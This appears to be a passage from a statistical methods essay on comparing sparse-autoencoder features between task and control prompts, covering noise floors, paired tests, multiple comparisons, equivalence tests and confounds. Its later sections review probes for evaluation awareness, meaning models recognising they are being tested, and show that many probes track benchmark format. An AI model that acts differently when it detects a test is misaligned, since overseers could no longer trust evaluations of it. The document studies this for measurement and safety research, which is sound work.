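Two random sets would share 50 × 50 / 16,384 features on average, or about 0.15 of a feature. That baseline is too low because some features are active more often than others. If 30 of the 50 are active on nearly every prompt, two unrelated sentences will share those 30 and overlap by 0.43. In the comparison of tasks, removing those 30 leaves 20 features for each prompt, of which 16 are shared, so the overlap falls to 0.67.

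A researcher also needs to measure the noise floor, which is how much activations differ between prompts of the same condition, because neither baseline gives it. One way is to replace "How long did the journey take?" with a paraphrase such as "Find the time between leaving and arriving". If the two versions overlap by 0.85, as the two conditions did, changing the task made no visible difference beyond changing the words. If they overlap by 0.96, the lower overlap between conditions suggests that changing the task had more effect than rewording would. A significance test is needed to decide whether a gap from the noise floor exceeds chance variation, and an equivalence test to decide whether it is small enough to ignore.

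### The noise floor in real models

Karne measured how much the features active at the last token overlapped between 300 English sentences and their paraphrases in Gemma-3-27B. The overlap averaged 0.63 across the layers. English sentences paired with unrelated Russian ones still overlapped by 0.13, far more than chance would give. At layer 31, for example, about 22 features were active per text, and random sets of that size would overlap by less than 0.001.

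These paraphrases reworded the whole sentence, whereas a matched control rewords only the instruction. Mei and Ma came closer to that by editing 1,000 prompts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater", without changing the request. They compared features at the last token of a phrase that every version kept. The averages below cover 27 sparse autoencoders trained on eight models.

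| Edit | Example | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Word swap | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.78 |
| Punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 |
| Instruction about the response | "Restate and answer this same request:" in front | 0.39 |
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window in front | 0.38 |
| Format wrapper | "Prompt:" in front | 0.38 |
| Distracting context | A note to ignore, about bicycles, in front | 0.36 |

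Putting a few words in front of the text changed more than half of the combined set of active features. An overlap of 0.4 between the journey prompt and a null prompt would therefore not be evidence of a task effect, since an irrelevant sentence might produce the same overlap. When Mei and Ma blocked attention to the added context in Pythia, the feature changes shrank to less than a tenth of their size, so most of the effect came through attention.

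The overlap also depends on how the sets are built. When Karne used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token, overlaps rose to nearly 1 and no longer separated the conditions well from their baselines. A sparse autoencoder with 16 times as many features gave lower overlaps throughout. A noise floor therefore applies only to the model, layer, token position and sparse autoencoder used to measure it.

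Some researchers compare only the k most active features, which makes all the sets the same size. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder shared by different models to compare their top 32 features on the same text. The overlaps were about 0.6, meaning 24 of 32 features in common, against a chance level of about 0.001. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) repeated its comparison for several values of k and found at each value that inputs from one domain overlapped most in the middle layers.

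### Matched pairs of texts

The LessWrong post also used Jaccard overlap on matched texts, but it varied the wording rather than the task. It collected 241 sets of short texts with roughly the same content in different forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". For each topic and form, it looked for specialist features, which are active on those texts and rarely on other topics. It then measured the overlap between the specialists for different forms of the same topic.

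The average overlap was 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma 2 9B, and about a third of the pairs had no specialists in common. The post concludes that specialists respond mainly to form, not meaning. It compares these overlaps with 1, the value expected from features that respond perfectly to meaning. But the overlap between two batches of texts in the same form might also be below 1, and it would have been a better baseline.

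The measured overlap depended heavily on which features were counted. Among the 20 most active features, whether specialists or not, different forms of a topic shared 19 per cent in GPT-2 and 60 per cent in Gemma. Reporting only the specialists would make Gemma's responses to the different forms look almost entirely separate, even though most of its strongest features were the same.

A feature counted as active on a text if its activation was at least 5.0. The post calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary but argues that this matters little because the threshold is the same for every feature and category. However, activation scales can differ between models, so 5.0 may be strict for one model and lenient for another. Repeating the analysis at other thresholds would show whether the low overlaps depend on this choice.

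### The features that are not shared

In the invented example, each prompt activates four features that the other doesn't, which may be because their values are near the threshold. Many sparse autoencoders give each feature a learned threshold and set its activation to zero below it, so a feature just above its threshold under one instruction can drop to zero under the other after a tiny change. Karne found that 11.6 per cent of active features at layer 31 were within 10 per cent of their threshold. That would be about six features in a set of 50, more than enough to account for the four.

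To check whether a difference depends on the threshold, researchers can vary the threshold and see whether the same features stay active in only one condition. They can also compare the activations before the threshold is applied. A drop from 8 to 0 is hard to attribute to the threshold, but a drop from just above it to just below is not a meaningful change. Other sparse autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, so a feature can drop out without weakening if another becomes stronger.

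Some of the four features may respond to the words of the instruction. The word "journey" might activate a travel feature on the train sentence, whatever the task. Researchers can check which tokens the feature is active on, both in the instruction and in unrelated text. They can also reword the instruction as "Find the time between leaving and arriving", which sets the same task without the word "journey". A feature that depends on that word should then stop activating.

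Features that are active in only one condition may be the few components the task depends on, or they may be close to the activation threshold and come and go. Those the task depends on should reappear across sentences and paraphrases. A feature that is active at random half the time will be active under the task and silent under the control in a quarter of pairs, but the chance of this happening in all of five pairs is only about one in a thousand.

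Mei and Ma use repetition this way to find features that respond to edits rather than tasks. They select features that change strongly and in the same direction for at least four of five versions of an edit, then test them on new versions. The selected features changed in the expected direction 95 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for features chosen at random from the same pool of strongly changing features.

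### Distortions of scale

A few very large activations can dominate cosine similarity. For example, two vectors with 101 entries could both have 100 as their first entry, while each of the other 100 entries is 1 in one vector and −1 in the other. Their cosine similarity would be (10,000 − 100) / (10,000 + 100), or about 0.98, but without the first entry it would be −1.

Language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these values made a single direction account for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. They also cite a 2021 study by Timkey and van Schijndel, in which a few dimensions dominated the cosine similarity between representations of words in context.

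A dominant direction can also inflate the overlap between sets of active features. At tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features in a standard sparse autoencoder were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction. If the same 63 were active under two instructions, the overlap would be at least 63/65, or 0.97, even if the remaining feature differed.

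The features that represent this direction also vary between training runs. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a second sparse autoencoder trained on the same model, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. A component that looks task-specific in one autoencoder could therefore be an artifact of how that autoencoder was trained. The problem was weaker in Llama and absent in the two Gemma 2 models.

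Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the sparse autoencoder and added it back to the output. With this change, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features in the affected models had a counterpart in another run. Excluding features aligned with that direction from the ranking worked about as well and required no retraining. They did not test these remedies on task and control prompts, but a researcher could apply the same exclusions before computing a cosine or an overlap. Dropping the first token, where massive activations often occur, is not always enough. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

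Comparing features can also miss differences that the sparse autoencoder did not capture. The autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance, but it left a third of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A task effect in that third would not appear in any feature. This is a reason to compare the residual stream as well.

Feature activity can also follow the norm of the residual stream. In Lee's study, several features that seemed to distinguish types of statement were correlated with the norm at layer 12, by up to 0.91 in absolute value. The direction of greatest variance at that layer tracked the norm almost perfectly. It explained 92 per cent of the variance, but only 26 per cent after Lee scaled every vector to the same length. The study is exploratory. Lee used 85 prompts and displayed the features on the same prompts used to select them,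 so a correlation as high as 0.91 may not be typical.

If the journey question made every vector 10% longer, many unrelated features could rise together, and some would cross their thresholds. Comparing the norms of the two conditions would show whether this had happened. Repeating the comparison with vectors of equal length would show which differences remain.

### Feature absorption

A feature can be inactive even when the information it represents is present. One cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over the role of a general one. Because a sparse autoencoder is trained to use few features, it may learn a "departure time" feature whose direction already includes the direction for clock times. When that feature is active on 9:40, the general "clock time" feature adds little and may not activate.

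Suppose the journey question leads the model to represent 9:40 as a departure time, but the word-count question doesn't. The "clock time" feature would then be inactive during the journey task and active during the word count. A researcher might conclude that the model ignores clock times when working out a journey, even though it does use them.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found a related effect in simulations where the true features were known. When two true features occurred together, the sparse autoencoder activated few unexpected features, but some of its features that had been active for each one alone stopped activating. The losses were mostly small, with overlaps between 0.8 and 1.

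To check for absorption, a researcher can project the residual stream onto the silent feature's direction. If the projection is as large as before, the information is probably still present and another feature is carrying it. The researcher can look for the replacement among active features with similar directions, but similar directions don't guarantee a similar role. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that two features in Pythia-160M, one responding to "they" and the other to "he/she", had directions with a cosine similarity of 0.76 but were never active on the same token.

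### Why a small difference can matter

A later component responds to a change in the residual stream only as far as the change lies along a direction the component reads. If w is that direction, with its length giving the strength of the connection, and δ is the change, the component's input changes by

w · δ = |w| |δ| cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. With a w of length 10, a shift of 0.5 straight along it changes the input by 5, while a shift of 20 at right angles to it changes nothing. Cosine similarity and the difference in means would both rank the shift of 20 as far more important.

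Mei and Ma measured how prompt edits affected linear classifiers trained to recognise harmful prompts from the features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. In these classifiers, each feature shifts the score by exactly its change multiplied by its weight. Edits that left the request intact changed between 4.2 and 9.5 per cent of the classifiers' decisions. The average size of the feature changes poorly predicted how far an edit pushed the score towards the wrong answer. The signed sum of the weighted changes was a much better predictor, and totals from one set of edits had a correlation of about 0.9 with the effect of new ones. Whether a decision flipped also depended on how close the original score was to the boundary. The classifiers stand in for the model's later layers, which are not linear and may combine features in other ways.

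Features with similar directions may affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features by direction between sparse autoencoders trained on the same vision model, then tested whether the matched features had similar effects on the output. Between 12 and 70 per cent of the pairs passed the test, depending on the model and layer.

In the hypothetical example with an overlap of 0.85, one of the eight unshared features could be what later layers use to determine whether the answer is "ninety-five minutes" or "nine", while the other seven could have no effect. The overlap would still be 0.85 if none of the eight affected the answer.

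## When do the data show a difference, and when do they show sameness?

A language model produces practically the same activations every time it processes the same prompt, so the uncertainty in a comparison comes from the choice of prompts. A researcher tests a few dozen prompts to draw a conclusion about all prompts that set the same task, but another few dozen might have given a different result.

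### Why pairs count as pairs

In a matched control, each sentence appears under both instructions, so each pair gives one difference in activation. The test uses the average difference and its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Suppose the clock-time feature's activation has a standard deviation of 2 across 40 sentences under each question, but the journey and word-count questions give nearly the same activation for any one sentence, so the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.10. The standard error is then 0.10/√40, or about 0.016. Treating the 80 activations as two unrelated groups gives a standard error of √(2²/40 + 2²/40), or about 0.45, because the variation between sentences no longer cancels. A true difference of 0.1 would be about six standard errors in the paired analysis and less than a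 quarter of one in the unpaired analysis.

A researcher who ignores the pairing is likely to miss small task effects. Graphs can also hide these effects, as Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011) point out in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*. Error bars on the two averages don't show how strongly the paired measurements are correlated, so readers can't use them to judge the difference. Graphing the difference within each pair avoids this problem.

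### A thousand tokens from one template

Researchers can easily make more prompts by inserting new sentences into the same template, such as "How long did the journey take?" followed by the sentence. But every prompt then shares any quirks of the template's wording. If that wording raises a feature's activation, it does so across all of them, and the result looks very consistent even though the template caused it.

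Suppose a feature's average task effect varies between pairs of templates with a standard deviation of τ, and between sentences within a pair with a standard deviation of σ. With k pairs of templates and n different sentences in each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(τ²/k + σ²/(kn))

If τ is 0.3 and σ is 0.5, one pair of templates with 1,000 sentences gives a standard error of 0.30, and adding more sentences hardly reduces it. Ten pairs with ten sentences each give 0.11. A researcher who has one pair and treats the sentences as independent would report 0.5/√1,000, or 0.016, which is about 19 times too small. The researcher couldn't detect this error from the data, because τ can't be estimated from a single wording. Counting tokens instead of sentences makes the underestimate worse, since tokens in the same sentence also share their context. A thousand tokens from one template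 can provide little more information about the task in general than one observation.

Brain imaging studies have the same problem with pictures and words. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found that the usual analyses did not account for variation between stimuli in the way needed to generalize to new ones. Strictly speaking, each study's conclusions applied only to the faces or words it used.

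Research on whether language models recognise that they are being tested shows how much the wording of prompts matters. Several groups average a model's activations over prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract the average over prompts that resemble ordinary use. They treat the resulting vector as the model's representation of being tested, and score the model by how well the vector separates new prompts of the two kinds at the best layer. Two studies reached different conclusions about whether this score rises or falls with model size.

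Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six introductions that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use. Pairing each evaluation introduction with each ordinary-use one, with the same task texts throughout, gave 36 directions for each of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across the pairs, and was positive for 21 and negative for 15. Changing only the ordinary-use introduction could move it from −0.82 to +0.94. The correlations in both published studies fell within the full range.

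A correlation over four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the 400 scoring prompts into halves and calculated the trend for each pair of introductions separately on each half. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, so each pair had its own fairly repeatable trend.

The directions depended far more on the introductions than on the task texts. Two directions from the same pair of introductions and separate halves of the texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37. A single text was enough to recover a pair's direction with a similarity of 0.99. But in a set of prompts from one of the earlier studies, whose items varied in surface form, a single item gave a similarity of only 0.14.

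Noël also calculated how reliably such scores distinguish models, using a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1:

R = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × wording)/k + V(model × item)/n + V(rest)/(kn)]

Here V is variance, k is the number of wordings and n is the number of blocks of scoring prompts. V(model × wording) is large if different wordings rank the models differently. With one wording, R was 0.018. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. If the models differed as much as the published scores imply, about nine wordings would raise R to the conventional standard of 0.80. With the differences Noël measured, no number of wordings would be enough.

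These figures come from four models in one family, and they vary widely between families. Differences between models made up 0.8 per cent of the variance in Qwen2.5, 3.2 per cent in Qwen3 and 13 per cent in OLMo-2, so the figure of nine is not a general rule for other experiments. In all three families, though, wording changed the comparison between models more than the choice of scoring prompts did.

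The same reasoning applies to a matched control, although it compares tasks rather than models. A researcher could write several versions each of the journey question and the word-count question, combine them, and check how much the task effect varies between wordings. Six versions of each give 36 combinations but only 12 wordings, so the combinations aren't independent. Treating the 36 combinations in Noël's analysis as independent raised the apparent reliability of the full design from 0.26 to 0.63.

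### Significant under one task but not the other

A common argument for calling a component task-specific is that it responds significantly to the input under the task but not under the control. The statistician Andrew Gelman explained the mistake in a 2005 blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, and he and Hal Stern developed the point in an article the following year. With Gelman's numbers divided by ten, a feature's response to clock times might look like this:

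| | Response to clock times | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey question | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.012 |
| Word-count question | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Difference | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.29 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true value were zero, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The response is significant under the journey question and not under the word-count question, but the difference between the two responses is well within what chance could produce, so these data can't show that the feature is task-specific.

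Because the claim is about the interaction, the researcher should test the interaction directly. The researcher calculates it as in the two-by-two design, once for each pair of sentences (one with a clock time and one without), then tests whether the average differs from zero. The standard error of 1.4 in the table assumes that the two responses are independent. It could be much smaller when the same sentences appear under both questions, so this test can also detect interactions that a comparison of p-values would miss.

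*Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a prominent experiment in which the hormone oxytocin significantly affected how much money people handed over in a trust game (p = 0.04, one-sided) but not in a control game that involved only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin affects trust specifically, but they had not tested whether its effects in the two games differed. It is also a mistake to conclude that two effects are the same because both are significant, since they can still be very different in size.

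To count how often this happens, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals and found 157 that compared effects in a way that could lead to the error. Of these, 78 tested the interaction and 79 made the error at least once. Of a further 120 articles on cellular and molecular neuroscience, at least 25 made the error and none used the correct test. The researchers were convinced that the missing test would have been significant in about a third of the erroneous cases in the main sample, so not all the conclusions were wrong. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that the error was just as common a decade later in neuroscience studies that compared the sexes.

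Showing that an effect is specific to one location also requires comparing locations directly. If damage to one brain region significantly impairs memory and damage to two others does not, we can't conclude that the first region has a special role without comparing its effect with theirs. Likewise, finding a significant task effect in one attention head but not in its neighbours doesn't show that the head differs from them.

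### Thousands of features, a few dozen prompts

A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive in one case out of 20. If a sparse autoencoder has 16,384 features and none of them responds to the task, the expected number of apparent task effects is

16,384 × 0.05 ≈ 819

This expectation holds whether or not the features are independent, though the actual number will vary more if they tend to rise and fall together. A researcher who picks the 20 most significant features and looks for a common theme will usually have plenty of features to choose from.

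The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent level by the number of tests, here 16,384. A feature counts only if its p-value is below about 0.000003. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5 per cent or less, but it also misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/16,384. All features up to that rank pass. At rank 100, for example, the limit is about 0.0003.

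Both corrections need accurate p-values, which are hard to obtain for features that are zero on most prompts. One way to estimate them is to flip the signs of the differences at random many times and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. This works because, if the task has no effect, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. With ten pairs there are 1,024 ways to assign the signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. No feature could pass the Bonferroni threshold with fewer than 20 pairs.

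Effect sizes estimated on the prompts used to select features tend to be too large, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. Among 16,384 independent features with no task effect, the largest average difference would typically be about four standard errors from zero by chance alone. Real effects tend to be overestimated too, because a feature is more likely to be selected when chance inflates its measured effect.

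The solution is to select features on one set of prompts and measure them on another. If no feature responds to the task, about 819 would pass on the first set, and about 20 of those would pass again in the same direction on the second. The second set should also use new templates, because otherwise a feature that responds to the word "journey" will pass both times.

Researchers select among analyses as well as features, for instance when they try several layers, thresholds or similarity measures and report the one that gives the clearest result. Noël describes doing this. One criterion for repeatable trends was that their signs agree between halves of the scoring prompts in 75 per cent of combinations, but they agreed in only 70 per cent. Noël then changed the criterion to 90 per cent agreement among the steepest quarter of trends, which they met, but later discarded this change and relied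 on the correlation between trends instead. After seeing the results, Noël also advised leaving out the first and last layers, but withdrew the advice when it did not clearly hold up on new wordings.

### A non-significant difference is not sameness

A test can fail to find a difference because the component responds equally in both conditions or because there are too few prompts. To support sameness, a researcher has to fix in advance an amount that would matter, called the equivalence margin, and show that the difference is smaller.

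*Equivalence Tests* explains the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. With D for the average difference, SE for its standard error and Δ for the margin, the researcher calculates

(D + Δ)/SE and (D − Δ)/SE

An equivalence test uses two statistics to check whether the true difference lies between −Δ and +Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference worth caring about. The first must be far enough above zero to rule out a true difference of −Δ or less, and the second far enough below zero to rule out one of +Δ or more. Unlike an ordinary test, which assumes no difference and looks for evidence against that, an equivalence test assumes a difference worth caring about, so scarce data make it harder to show sameness.

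Suppose the clock-time feature differs by 0.02 on average between the journey and word-count questions over 40 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the margin is 0.05. The standard error is 0.0158, which gives test statistics of 4.4 and −1.9. Both tests pass at the 5 per cent level, because the first statistic is above 1.68 and the second is below −1.68. With ten pairs, the standard error is 0.0316 and the statistics are 2.2 and −0.9. The thresholds are now 1.83 and −1.83, so the first test passes but the second fails.

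*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that one can reach the same decision more quickly by checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90 rather than 95 per cent because each of the two tests uses a 5 per cent significance level.

| Pairs | Average difference | 90 per cent interval | p-value for a difference | Conclusion with a margin of 0.05 |
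|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | 0.54 | Nothing settled |
| 40 | 0.02 | −0.007 to 0.047 | 0.21 | Sameness supported |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.012 to 0.028 | Below 0.001 | A real difference, but within the margin |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 | Below 0.001 | A difference larger than the margin |

The first two rows both show a non-significant difference, but only the second supports sameness. In the third row, the difference is significant but the feature still counts as equivalent, because with enough prompts even a trivial difference becomes detectable. The calculation treats the pairs as independent. If all 40 pairs used the same two templates, the result would support sameness only for those two wordings.

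It also applies only to the average. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and roughly normal differences, about 60 per cent of sentences would differ by more than 0.05 in either direction. To claim that the feature responds equally to each sentence, a researcher would need to show that these individual differences are small too, for example by comparing them with the noise floor.

Neuroscientists have used equivalence tests for a very similar question. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe* compared how individual neurons responded in different stories. Because most comparisons showed no significant difference, it added two one-sided tests to check whether the responses were equivalent.

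### Choosing the margin

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, so a researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the data can always make it wide enough to show sameness. In the example with 40 pairs, any margin above 0.047 would support sameness. Reporting that figure lets readers who prefer a stricter margin draw their own conclusion.

Medicine offers a good model for choosing the smallest difference that matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre scale. Patients start to describe themselves as slightly better rather than the same when their rating changes by 9 millimetres, so a smaller difference between treatments can count as negligible.

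For a component in a language model, the closest equivalent is the smallest change in activation known to alter the model's behaviour. A researcher could raise and lower the clock-time feature in small steps during the journey task and record how large the change must be before the answer, or the probability of the correct answer, begins to shift. If changes below 0.2 had no measurable effect, a margin of 0.05 would be cautious. But the researcher has to find this threshold using prompts on which the model is close to changing its answer, because large changes in activation may have little effect when the model gives one answer a very high probability. Small changes in many features can also add up, so a margin that is safe for one feature may be too wide for a whole layer.

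If there is no such threshold, the margin could be a small fraction of the component's response to the input. In the two-by-two design, clock times raised the activation by about 3.9, so 0.05 is just over 1 per cent of the response. A difference that small would support describing the feature as mainly an input analyser, but wouldn't show that the difference has no effect.

Some studies base the margin on how much data they have. The single-neuron study used a formula that gives wider margins when there are fewer trials. *The organizational principles of de-differentiated topographic maps in somatosensory cortex* used the size of effect that could be detected 33 per cent of the time. Margins like these depend on what an experiment can detect, not on how large a difference must be to matter. Two studies of the same component could therefore reach different conclusions about sameness because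 one used more prompts.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and supposedly asked it to judge their emotions. They then ran a standard analysis, deliberately without correcting for testing many locations at once, and found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations.

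*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its simplest example is an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. When the network was given 300 film reviews, many of its activity patterns correlated with the reviews' sentiment at the 5 per cent significance level. A correction for multiple tests would remove most or all of these correlations, but it would not account for another result, which is that a probe trained on the same activations predicted sentiment better than chance. Random layers can pass on information from the words of a review without having been trained on what the words mean.

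The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained model and on many copies with random weights. If B is the number of random copies and b is how many give a result at least as strong as the trained model's, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. In a test on 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random copies.

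A third experiment kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on Pythia-160M's word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the locations of places. Probes on the random layers explained about 38 per cent, clearly less than probes on the trained model's final layers. The trained layers therefore contributed something, but much of the information was already in the word vectors.

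A random network can't follow either the journey question or the word-count question. If its activations on the train sentence differ between the two questions, the cause must be their wording, which attention mixes into the vectors for the sentence. If a trained model shows no larger difference, there is little reason to attribute that difference to the task. A larger difference wouldn't prove a task effect, because training could also make the model more sensitive to wording.

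The random-network baseline also matters when testing for sameness. A neuron in a random network may respond mainly to the current token and hardly at all to the instruction. It could then pass an equivalence test and look like a general-purpose input analyser, even though training never gave it a function.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. Beating one doesn't show that the model uses the information, or that only one explanation fits the data. Other baselines test narrower claims. Randomising one block of layers tests whether that block contributes, and shuffling the labels tests whether the result depends on them.

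Noël applied a baseline of this last kind to a published direction for recognising a test, which was built from pairs of prompts. Randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference removes the direction's meaning but keeps the trained model and the rest of the method. Across four models and two prompt formats, these meaningless directions scored between 70 and 116 per cent of the published values. The scoring prompts partly explain these high scores, because they were either multiple-choice questions or real user requests, and a simple classifier could separate the two kinds almost perfectly using only which words occurred in each prompt.

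## What besides the task can make activations differ?

A difference in activation can be statistically sound but unrelated to the task. It shows only that the component responds to something the task prompts share and the control prompts lack, and the task is rarely the only such difference between the two sets of prompts.

### Six common confounds

The most direct alternative explanation is the wording of the instruction, as when a travel feature responds to the word "journey" whatever the task. The same problem arises when researchers question a model about a text. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asks models whether a conversation came from a test or from ordinary use. Seventeen of its 20 questions mention evaluation explicitly, which may lead a model to rely on keywords. The other three therefore avoid the word and use less direct cues.

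Format is the layout of a prompt, such as a question with four lettered options, and genre is its style of writing, such as the impersonal tone of a textbook. Lettered options are common in exams and rare in conversation, so the layout alone helps a model predict what comes next. A component that contributes to this prediction could be active on any four-option question, whatever its subject.

Prompt length changes how attention heads divide their attention, and it can also distort summaries of a component's activity, such as its highest activation. Suppose a feature is active on a random 1 per cent of tokens in any text. It will be active at least once in about 39 per cent of 50-token texts and 87 per cent of 200-token texts, so its highest activation will tend to be larger in the longer texts. Noël found that length alone separated harmful from harmless requests in one dataset with an AUROC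 of 0.80. The AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.

Topic becomes a confound when each task has its own texts. If the journey questions are paired with sentences about trains and the word-count questions with sentences about cooking, a feature that responds to railways will look specific to the journey task.

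Differences in difficulty can make activations differ because a model is usually less certain of its next token in a harder task. A component that responds to this uncertainty would be more active in the harder task. Brain researchers have the same problem and often use reaction time to check for it. *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition* found that brain activity still reflected the difficulty of an upcoming task after a correction for reaction time. Language models have no comparable reaction time, but researchers can use the probability the model assigns to its answer.

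The last common confound is the answer, as it was for the French feature in the backdoor comparison. A component that promotes the word "minutes" will be more active after the journey question than after the word-count question, but it would be just as active before any other answer in minutes.

### Benchmark format and evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal representation of being tested. Researchers have looked for it by training probes to distinguish activations on benchmark questions from those on ordinary requests, but the two kinds of prompt also differ in many other ways. Noël found that in one commonly used collection, words such as "choice" and "would" indicated test prompts, while words such as "write" and "message" indicated ordinary ones.

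*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from context by moving content from one format into the other. The benchmark questions came from three standard tests, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The ordinary requests, called deployment prompts, came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning, as evaluation prompts in a casual format.

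The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the requests 113, so Devbunova selected 1,076 requests that matched the questions in length. The probes used the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual requests, as in earlier work, and the paired probe was trained on all four sets. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. Other layers gave similar results.

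| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The standard probe classified almost entirely by format. On average, changing from casual to benchmark format raised the share classified as evaluation by 97 percentage points, while changing from deployment to evaluation raised it by 2. For the paired probe, the increases were 3 and 96 points. Genre made little difference to the standard probe, which still classified almost none of the casual requests as evaluation after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone.

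The rewriting also introduced a confound. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in an answer in some of the rewritten requests. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. These answers had hidden part of the format effect, but an accidental difference like this could as easily have created a false effect.

Devbunova concludes that standard probes can't reliably separate evaluation from benchmark format, and leaves open whether models represent evaluation in some other way. The paired probe doesn't show that they do, because it may have learned to recognise the source of each set, for example by telling DeepSeek-V3's rewrites from the original benchmark questions. It classified every MuTual prompt as evaluation, even though the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that anyone is testing the model. Casual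 evaluation prompts from a new source would help to settle this. The study also covers only one model.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 32 models could themselves classify prompts from the same four sets. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.62. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.49, because it correctly classified over 90 per cent of the benchmark questions but almost none of the rewritten requests.

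In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues reworded a different collection of test and deployment prompts. Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy in classifying the prompts fell from 58 to 34 per cent, while probes trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers take this as evidence of a representation that doesn't depend on format. But the prompts came from the collection Noël had examined, in which test and deployment prompts also differ in topic. Rewording a multiple-choice question about the model's own situation doesn't turn it into a request for help with a message, so the probes could still have relied on topic.

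### How far do 16 matched pairs help?

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts taken from earlier work. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one contains wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The paper describes the pairs as matched in style, length and topic. As in the studies Noël examined, the average difference in activation between the paired prompts gives a direction for scoring new prompts. Here, the activations are taken at the last token.

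Tests of the direction covered six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Each test used 100 real conversations from the WildChat collection and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model.

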